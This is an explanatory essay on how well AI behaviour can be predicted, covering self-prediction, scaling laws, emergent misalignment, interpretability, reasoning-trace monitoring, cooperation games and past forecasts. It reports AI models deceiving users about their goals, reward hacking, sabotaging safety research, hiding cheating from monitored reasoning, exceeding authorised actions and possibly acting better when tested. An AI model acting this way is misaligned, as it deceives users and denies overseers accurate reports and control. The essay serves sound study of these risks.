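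The leading models weren't detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the data can't rule out a small advantage. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved the predictions they had practised. But it also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### What a correlation of 0.53 is worth

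The best method was to assume that a model would misbehave most in the situations where other models misbehave most, without querying the model itself.

Suppose the manager uses this method to guess in which of two situations her AI is more likely to misbehave. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.53 means she will be right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 51% for asking the AI about itself. The other models' average accounts for about 28% of the variation between situations (0.53 squared), so her typical error in estimating a rate would be about 15% smaller than if she guessed the same rate every time.

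A correlation also doesn't measure how high the rates are. If her AI misbehaved twice as often as the average model in every situation, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but if she relied on the average, she would expect half as many bad orders as she got.

The 0.53 is an average of very different results. The correlation was 0.89 for cheating on tasks and 0.83 for answering questions correctly, because models tend to cheat in the same situations and get the same questions wrong. It was only 0.30 for scenarios in which an agent could, for instance, blackmail someone. In two tests of how agents follow a company's policy, as the manager's purchasing AI must, it was 0.38 and −0.09. Models differed most from one another in these two tests, so the behaviour of other models was a poor guide.

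The method would be even harder to use on the first superhuman AI, because there would be no similar systems to average over. A forecaster would have only the records of less capable models, and would have to assume that the same situations would lead the new one to misbehave.

### Predicting choices from stated beliefs

More capable models can be easier to predict in another way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers to many questions fit together as if they came from a single belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher result. Each case had 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and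 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient is ill. For each decision, the chance of a "yes" depends on *z* through

logit(chance of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and *b* is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *a* and *b* for each question from one set of cases. In new cases, they worked out *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

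For the most capable models, the method put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse for weaker models. With the best models, a single stated probability gave the researchers over 90% of the improvement over guessing, so they hardly needed the other questions.

The strongest models also behaved consistently when the researchers presented the same decision in different ways. One version told the model to test the patient if the chance of disease, *z*, was above a third. Another told it that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as testing a healthy one. A third offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. This bet is worth taking when 2*z* is greater than 1 − *z*, which is again when *z* is above a third. Weaker models often needed to be surer that the patient was ill before they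 would bet, but presenting the decision as a bet made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models.

Models acted consistently on what they told Smolin and Wilder about the world, but predicted their own behaviour badly when Blandfort and Pawar asked about it. A doctor can be similar. Her estimate that a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease is a good guide to whether she will order a test, even if she has no idea how often she gives in to patients who demand antibiotics.

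Smolin and Wilder's questions also made it fairly clear what the model should aim for, and the model had nothing to gain by misreporting its belief. Their result therefore supports the view that someone who knows a capable agent's goal and beliefs can predict what it will do, but it doesn't help anyone discover a hidden goal. Even the beliefs can shift while a model thinks. When the researchers had two of the models write out their reasoning first, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning they wrote. This fits the Hot Mess finding that errors vary more after longer reasoning.

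### Answering questions and doing a job

Both studies relied heavily on short questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers to such questions poorly predict what an agent will do. A typical questionnaire describes a moral dilemma in a few sentences and offers two or three responses. In one example they criticise, the model must imagine being a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

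They describe four differences between this and a real job. An agent receives a stream of emails, files and chat messages in which nobody has marked the morally important fact. It has to build its own actions from many small steps instead of picking one from a list. It sees the result of each step and adapts. And the software around the model prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, which changes how it reasons.

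In a questionnaire, the purchasing AI would learn that a certificate is forged and that it can either report the forgery or place the order. At work, it might receive the certificate as the ninth attachment to an email about delivery dates. It could answer the questionnaire correctly and still place the order at work because it never checked the certificate.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when working as agents. They admit the evidence is preliminary, and whether a model's answers match its actions could well vary between behaviours. The manager can reduce the problem by testing her AI on realistic orders with forged certificates among the attachments. But she would need to make sure the AI couldn't tell it was being tested, since it might behave better if it could.

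### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

So far the model being predicted already exists. AI developers also want to predict what a model will be like before they spend a fortune on training it. They can do this well for one quantity, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data, following what researchers call a scaling law. The most common version is

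loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If *α* were 0.3, for instance, a model with ten times as many weights would have half as large a second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

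Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found such laws even in models with 4 million weights, which take less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. But the law appeared only after they carefully tuned the training settings, such as how much to change the weights at each step. They couldn't see the law reliably when they tried 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but could estimate it accurately with 256. They advise caution about using the smallest models to predict the loss of much larger ones, since small errors in the estimates add up.

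People can't reliably tell what a model can do from its loss alone. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, got worse, varied erratically or showed no trend. The results also depended on the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, one research team's models improved smoothly, while another team's alternately improved and got worse.

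Sudden jumps are especially hard to forecast because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the smaller models that come before a jump all perform about the same. Some jumps result from how the test is scored. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to score a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90% and then 99%, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 0.1% to 35% and then 90%. Scoring only complete answers can therefore make steady improvement on each digit look like a sudden new ability.

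*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed that scoring methods don't fully explain sudden jumps in ability as models grow. The researchers trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly hadn't. The split remained when the researchers used a gradual score instead of counting correct answers. The chance that a model succeeded rose fairly smoothly with its size.

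Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In one task, the model had to notice that a sequence was repeating and continue it. Some of the small models never learned to do this. All the models of the two largest sizes did, each abruptly and at a different time.

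*Position* (2025) credits Eric Michaud and colleagues with one explanation for why abrupt learning produces a smooth loss: the loss combines a huge number of separate skills, some useful far more often than others. Similarly, a city's total electricity use changes smoothly even though each household switches its kettle on abruptly.

A developer who could afford a hundred training runs could therefore estimate how many of the resulting models would have a certain ability. But a company usually trains its largest model only once, and even if it knew the odds, it couldn't tell whether that model would have the ability. Still, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that simpler tasks can give some warning of abilities that will appear later.

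### How insecure code produced a Nazi sympathiser

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a result that few people had predicted. They gave GPT-4o, a helpful and mostly harmless model, a little extra training on about 6,000 programming requests. In each example, an apparently inexperienced user asked for code and received an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. But it also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, claim that AI should enslave humans, and praise Nazis. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

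Before publishing their result on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues ran a small survey to find out whether people could predict it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that people did not expect the result and that he knows of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, calls the surprise evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding".

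People disagree about how large the effect is. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to questions the researchers had selected. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected to this selection and pointed out that the rate was only about 4% to 6% in similar tests on another model, Qwen2.5. Evans replies, in effect, that a model that lies or sabotages work 5% of the time is already unacceptable. The objection matters more for predicting the rate than for deciding whether to use the model.

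The researchers looked for the cause by changing the training examples. The misalignment disappeared when they removed the security flaws. Most of it also disappeared when they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough; the model also had to be deceiving someone who trusted it.

Evans's explanation is that a language model plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that the extra training changed this character. Hardly any of the text that the model learned from describes an assistant that secretly harms programmers but is kind and honest to everyone else. Descriptions of generally malicious people are much more common, so training can more easily move the model in that direction. This would also explain why the insecure code had less effect on weaker models, which may not have detected that the answers were deceptive.

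In an earlier talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) offered a simpler hypothesis, that the training rewarded malice in one area and didn't reward the model for staying good elsewhere. The two ideas are compatible, but the simpler one doesn't explain why the model's behaviour changed towards malice instead of staying as it was.

If the explanation about character is right, other kinds of narrow bad behaviour should spread too, and they do. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to programming. When they used it to help with real safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation but not in tasks where it worked as an agent.

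Researchers failed to predict the first case but now have a partial explanation that helps them anticipate others. Evans says that nobody fully understands why some models react more strongly than others, and even copies of the same model with the same extra training end up misaligned to different degrees. The manager could infer that rewarding her AI for cheap orders, when some are cheap because of forged certificates, might affect more than its orders, but she couldn't infer how large the effect would be.

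### Looking inside the network

In the experiments on insecure code, researchers changed what went into the model and observed what came out. Interpretability researchers instead try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. They can record every number in the network, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent many concepts. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), superposition may also help explain why loss falls so regularly as models grow.

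In 2025, Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model's calculations. The second network's units, called features, mostly respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers could then trace which features led to a particular answer.

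When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". But those features could have been a by-product of the question that did nothing to cause the answer. To find out, the researchers switched off the Texas features and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than their activity alone that the Texas features helped to cause the original answer.

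They also found that the model plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". People had reasonably suspected that a system trained to predict the next word would choose its rhymes only at the end of the line.

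Tracing the calculation also showed that a model's description of its own method can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When someone asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This resembles Blandfort and Pawar's finding, since the answer gave the standard method for addition instead of the one the model had used.

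Baherwani and colleagues tested their explanation of why language models gain some abilities suddenly. Language models have parts called attention heads, which determine how much the model uses each earlier word when it processes the current one. The researchers suspected that models learn to continue a repeating sequence when several heads learn which earlier words to focus on. They took a version of a model saved just before it gained this ability and made up to 16 of its heads focus on the words they would focus on in the next saved version. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. The models were small, with at most 410 million weights, and the tasks were simple, but the test shows that the ability depended on where the heads focused.

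### Are these systems too complex to explain?

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation of a model's answers to only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that a person needed hours to understand an explanation even for a short text. Each explanation covered a single answer, but a forecaster wants to know what the model will do in situations nobody has tried.

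Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a large network is a complex system like a brain or the weather, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of weak interactions. A leading model can take up terabytes of storage, so nobody should expect to compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. The obstacle is the number of parts, each of which people can understand, so this isn't quite cognitive closure.

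Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how a model called Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Their explanation worked well for the usual letters A to D, but only partly when they replaced these with random letters. In 2025, another DeepMind team decided to work less on a popular method of finding features after it did worse than simpler techniques at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, by finding broad patterns of activity that correspond to things like honesty and learning to control them, as meteorologists study storms without following every molecule.

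An explanation of the Texas features can be correct without covering the rest of the network, so the argument from size isn't decisive. But it is a strong argument against hoping to prove by inspection that a model has no dangerous goal. Researchers would have to understand everything in the model that might matter, because any part they didn't understand could contain the goal.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the field probably won't produce a highly reliable detector of deception. He argued that behavioural tests won't either, so developers should use both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also think that people can't yet rigorously evaluate a model's safety from its internal workings.

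The insecure-code experiments suggest that the two approaches can help each other. OpenAI researchers found features inside misaligned models that correspond to bad characters, and Evans compares controlling such features to turning a knob for evil up or down. The features are broad patterns of the sort that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study, and researchers found them by looking inside the network. The finding also supports the explanation that training had changed the models' character. Developers could check how active these features are after each round of training, which might give an early warning of misalignment even if nobody understood how the rest of the model worked.

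### Reading what a model writes to itself

Reasoning models seem easier to inspect because people can read their intermediate steps. Evans describes a case where someone asked about the goals of the model that had learned to cheat. The model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Anyone reading the answer would have needed to read the reasoning too to avoid being deceived.

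This works every time only if the reasoning includes whatever determined the answer, and often it doesn't. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the right answer into test questions. They reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. So the manager may find a bad reason for an order in her AI's written reasoning, but if she finds none, there may still have been one.

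Developers can also make the problem worse by accident. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Similarly, a manager who penalised her AI for suspicious reasoning might make its reasoning look better without changing its orders.

Evans is uncertain whether more capable models will be harder to monitor. Models are rapidly getting better at solving problems without writing anything down, which gives them more opportunity to leave a plan out of their written reasoning. But current models don't seem good at controlling which thoughts they write down, so a model might still reveal a plan it was trying to hide. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. If this continues, people will lose one of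 their easiest ways to anticipate what a model will do, at a time when its actions are starting to matter more.

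## Whether kinder behaviour comes with greater capability: the measurements

A general rule about how models behave becomes more useful if people can no longer read a model's reasons. If researchers found that more capable models reliably treat people better, the manager could trust next year's purchasing AI more than this year's without understanding either. Researchers can look for such a rule in both people and AI models, since people differ in intelligence and models differ in capability.

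### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without talking, to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used a version in which each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other earns 12. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But when the same two people play repeatedly, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

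Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined results from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The study compared universities rather than individual students, and universities with high scores may differ from the others in many other ways.

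Proto and colleagues measured volunteers' intelligence directly with a reasoning test. Two days later, they invited the volunteers back to play games with people of similar ability, without telling them how they had formed the groups. After each round there was a 75% chance that the game would continue, and when a game ended, everyone got a new partner. The more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally often at first, but by the end the more intelligent group cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the other group about 40%.

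Much of the gap arose because players in the less intelligent group were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Defecting at that point gains 2 points. But the game would last three more rounds on average, and if the partner retaliated by defecting for the rest of it, both would earn 25 points a round instead of 48. The defector would then lose an average of 69 points over those rounds.

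That doesn't mean they cared more about their partners. When the researchers reduced the chance of another round to 50%, the average loss from retaliation fell from 69 points to 23. Players could still gain by cooperating, but by less, and both groups cooperated at similarly low rates in all but one session. In the main experiment, the researchers also asked players whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly.

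In these experiments, players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew their partners' intelligence, because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. A superhuman AI would presumably know how intelligent every human it dealt with was.

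### Generosity and callousness

People can benefit from cooperating in a repeated game, so the dictator game is a better test of whether they care about others. One player divides some money with a stranger, who has to accept the split and can't do anything in return. The evidence on whether more capable people give more is thin and inconsistent. *Social preferences and cognitive reflection* reports that students with higher SAT maths scores gave more, but students with higher university grades gave less.

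There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites research in which people with better verbal ability were more likely to give to charity, and gave more, even after the researchers accounted for income, wealth and education.

Personality tests cover far more people. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined hundreds of samples to measure how personality traits correlate with general mental ability. The correlation was −0.01 for agreeableness, a broad trait that includes being considerate and cooperative, and 0.00 for cooperation alone. For compassion, it was 0.21, which means the more intelligent of two people would also be the more compassionate about 57% of the time, if both traits roughly follow a bell curve.

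Even this modest result may not hold up. The 17 samples on compassion included 357,568 people, so one or two very large studies could have dominated the average. In an appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones report that some of their correlations became weaker when they left out their largest study. The result also depends on the kind of intelligence. For fluid ability, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation with compassion was −0.05.

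*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies to examine how intelligence relates to psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, three traits that involve disregard for other people. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence, so people with more psychopathic traits tended to be very slightly less intelligent. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier review of 48 samples, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, found no consistent relationship between these traits and intelligence, and so no support for the popular idea of the evil genius.

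This gives a little support to Peter Railton's suggestion that people without moral sensitivity tend to have other problems. Lower intelligence went with the impulsive and criminal behaviour in psychopathy, but was unrelated to a talent for manipulating people with superficial charm. The link between psychopathy and lower intelligence may be stronger in some groups, since seven studies with available raw data gave a combined correlation of −0.32. But the participants in those studies weren't typical, because they had unusually high psychopathy scores and below-average intelligence.

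Overall, intelligence is a poor predictor of kindness in people. This fits the orthogonality thesis, though a strong correlation wouldn't have refuted it. Such a correlation would also have been hard to apply to AI, because nearly all humans grow up depending on others, and intelligence may make people kinder only in combination with that upbringing.

### Reasoning models that keep their money

Researchers often use a public goods game to test whether AI models cooperate. Suppose four players have 10 units each and decide how much to put into a common pool. The organiser doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If everyone gives everything, the pool of 40 becomes 80 and each player gets 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 10. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pool of 30 becomes 60 and each player gets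 15, so the fourth, who also kept 10, ends up with 25.

Each unit a player gives is worth two units to the group but returns only half a unit to the giver. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own total should therefore give nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a single round of this game, giving either everything or nothing. The models also played the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. The study compared models that answer straight away with reasoning models from the same company, and ran each game 100 times per model. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second is for the model with it.

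| Models | Gave in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% | 41%, 32% |

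The reasoning version was less generous in every case, but by widely varying amounts. Google's reasoning model almost stopped cooperating, while Anthropic's was only slightly less generous.

It's also hard to say from these results which models are kind. DeepSeek-V3 gave a stranger half its money in the dictator game but cooperated only 3% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 never gave anything to the common pool but gave away 28% in the dictator game, where a purely selfish player would give nothing. Someone who had seen only one of these games would have predicted the others badly.

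Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions while giving less. But GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 players earned less. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740.

So o1's reasoning didn't serve even its own interests well over ten rounds. The more intelligent students in the experiment by Proto and colleagues avoided this mistake, but they knew they would probably meet the same partner again. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated.

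In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let players enforce cooperation. Seven AI agents played fifteen rounds, with 20 tokens each in every round, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6 instead of doubling. Before contributing, each agent joined one of two groups. In one group, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave the other agent one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

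Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, a model without explicit reasoning, gave an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment that inspired the design. GPT-4o gave 13.7. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini gave 9.2 and 5.4, and they joined the group with rewards and punishments less than half the time.

### The same model with more thinking

GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Varying how much a single model reasons is a better test, but the results conflict.

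Claude 3.7 Sonnet became somewhat less generous when Li and Shirado switched on its extended thinking. GPT-4o's generosity fell much more, from giving 96% of the time in the public goods game to 33% when they had it work through fifteen steps before deciding. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable thinking, gave more at higher settings. It gave 9.3 tokens on average at the lowest setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Even at the highest setting, about 30% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

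GPT-4o had to break the decision into smaller steps by itself, and the content of those steps may explain much of its result. In one trial, its steps were to compare the outcomes of giving and keeping, and then to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". In a game about dividing money, a model whose last step is to protect its own interests will naturally give less. With a different last step, such as considering what would be best for everyone, the extra thinking might have led to a different answer.

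The popular theory that people are generous by instinct and become selfish when they have time to think has the same weakness. Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from research suggesting this. Other researchers have tested the theory by distracting people, for example by having them memorise numbers, while they decide how much to give. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that the results are ambiguous. In some experiments distracted people gave more, in others it made no difference, and in one the effect depended on whether the task came early or late in the session.

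### Cooperating when it pays

Most of these models were out of date by 2026. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and found a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all reasoning models, played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while they exploited it.

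The reasoning models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, though reputation mattered less than how the partner played. Three older models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, cooperated with generous partners about 74% of the time.

De Melo and colleagues also had the models play the harmony game, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma but has different payoffs, so that a player always earns more by cooperating. The newer models cooperated 100% of the time, and the older ones only about 60%. The older models' explanations suggest that they often tried to match their partner without noticing that cooperating was better for themselves.

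This makes the older models' generosity in other games harder to interpret. Giving away money shows some concern for others when a person has worked out what it will cost them, but a model that also throws money away when nobody benefits may not have understood the game. A reasoning model that gives less than an older model could be less kind, or it could be better at working out the payoffs.

Better reasoning may make models better at finding out which behaviour earns more, as it seemed to do for the students. This would explain most of the results from the 2025 and 2026 studies, which seem to contradict each other. In a single round of the public goods game or the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by being selfish, and most of the reasoning models were selfish. In a long game with a generous partner, a player earns more by cooperating, and the newer models cooperated. The explanation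 doesn't fit every result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still gave 93% of the time in a single round.

The last round of a long game is a useful test of this explanation. Players who know that it is the last round have nothing to lose by defecting, because their partner can't retaliate. All three of the newer models generally defected against extortionate partners in this round, but they treated generous partners differently:

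- Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated.
- GPT-5.2 always defected.
- Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad one, it cooperated more often when the picture of the partner's face showed friendly emotions.

For 19 rounds, a supplier playing against Claude and GPT-5.2 would have had little reason to prefer either, but GPT-5.2 would have cheated it in the twentieth. De Melo and colleagues point out that this matters for AI agents that negotiate or buy things. For example, if the manager's AI behaves like GPT-5.2, it might pay a good supplier on time for years and then refuse to pay the last invoice before the contract ends.

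These three models come from the same generation and are about equally good at reasoning about the game, so a difference in capability is unlikely to explain why they ended it so differently. Differences in their training are a more likely reason. Claude's cooperation in the last round is consistent with benevolence, but also with a habit of cooperating with cooperative partners that involves no concern for them.

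The comparison between the generations is less clear. De Melo and colleagues note that the newer models differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training as well as in reasoning. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every choice but didn't ask the older ones to do so in the main runs, and this difference could have changed how the models played. Real partners also don't follow scripts, so a supplier who noticed that the AI was going to defect in the last round might defect in the round before.

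### What a game can show

The points in these games are imaginary, so no real person loses anything if a model defects. The games are also famous, and Li and Shirado avoided telling their models about the repeated rounds partly because the models might have read that cooperation works best in such games. In the 2026 study, all three reasoning models explained some of their choices by naming "tit-for-tat", a well-known strategy of copying the partner's last move. A model that recognises a game from a textbook may play it as the textbook recommends but behave differently when handling a real company's money.

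A superhuman AI would also be in an unfamiliar position. None of the models in these studies was superhuman in all areas. Players benefited from cooperating in the long games because their partners could retaliate, but an AI that no longer needed or feared people would be more like a player in the last round. We can't infer much about what that player will do from a high rate of cooperation in the first 19 rounds.

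### Tests by the developers

Developers also test their models before releasing them, for example to see whether the models deceive users or go beyond their permissions. They publish many of the results in documents called system cards. These tests can involve long tasks with realistic files and tools, so they are often closer to a purchasing AI's work than a game is. But the company that builds the model also chooses the tests, interprets the results and has a commercial interest in them. Outsiders can't easily repeat tests on an unreleased model.

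Comparing two system cards also can't isolate the effect of capability. If a company's new model is more capable and behaves better than the last one, its behaviour may have improved because the company put more effort into training it to behave well. Training can greatly change behaviour without a comparable change in capability, as it did in the insecure-code experiments.

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is a single case, and the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but it counts against the idea that good behaviour follows automatically from greater capability.

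An AI can exceed its authority because it is too eager to finish a task, so doing so doesn't show that the model was malicious. A purchasing AI might cancel a contract it had no permission to touch because it had found a cheaper one and thought the manager would be pleased, though the manager would still have to deal with the angry supplier.

OpenAI could have missed the problem if the model had recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

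## How past predictions about advanced AI have turned out

Tests can miss a problem even in a finished model, so forecasts about models that nobody has built yet deserve even more suspicion. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the predicted dates for many of them have passed. Most are about when machines will reach some level of ability, and fewer are about how the machines will behave once they get there. The manager should care more about forecasts of behavior, since a forecaster could be wrong about the year by decades and still be right about the forged certificates.

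### Dates and abilities

In 1957, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. A date that far off makes the subject seem urgent without putting the forecaster's reputation at risk any time soon.

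*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases and concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

Forecasters now often ask narrower questions, such as what score the best model will get on a certain test by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts such questions to a panel of AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, gives the median expert forecast for the best score as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the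 problems, almost five years early.

That set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 only raised the number solved by any model from three to five. The forecast was still probably too low, because a model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right only about one time in twenty.

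Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The story included numbers so that people could check it, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table compares some of their results with the panel's forecast. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI can repair real software.

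| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A separate survey: best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
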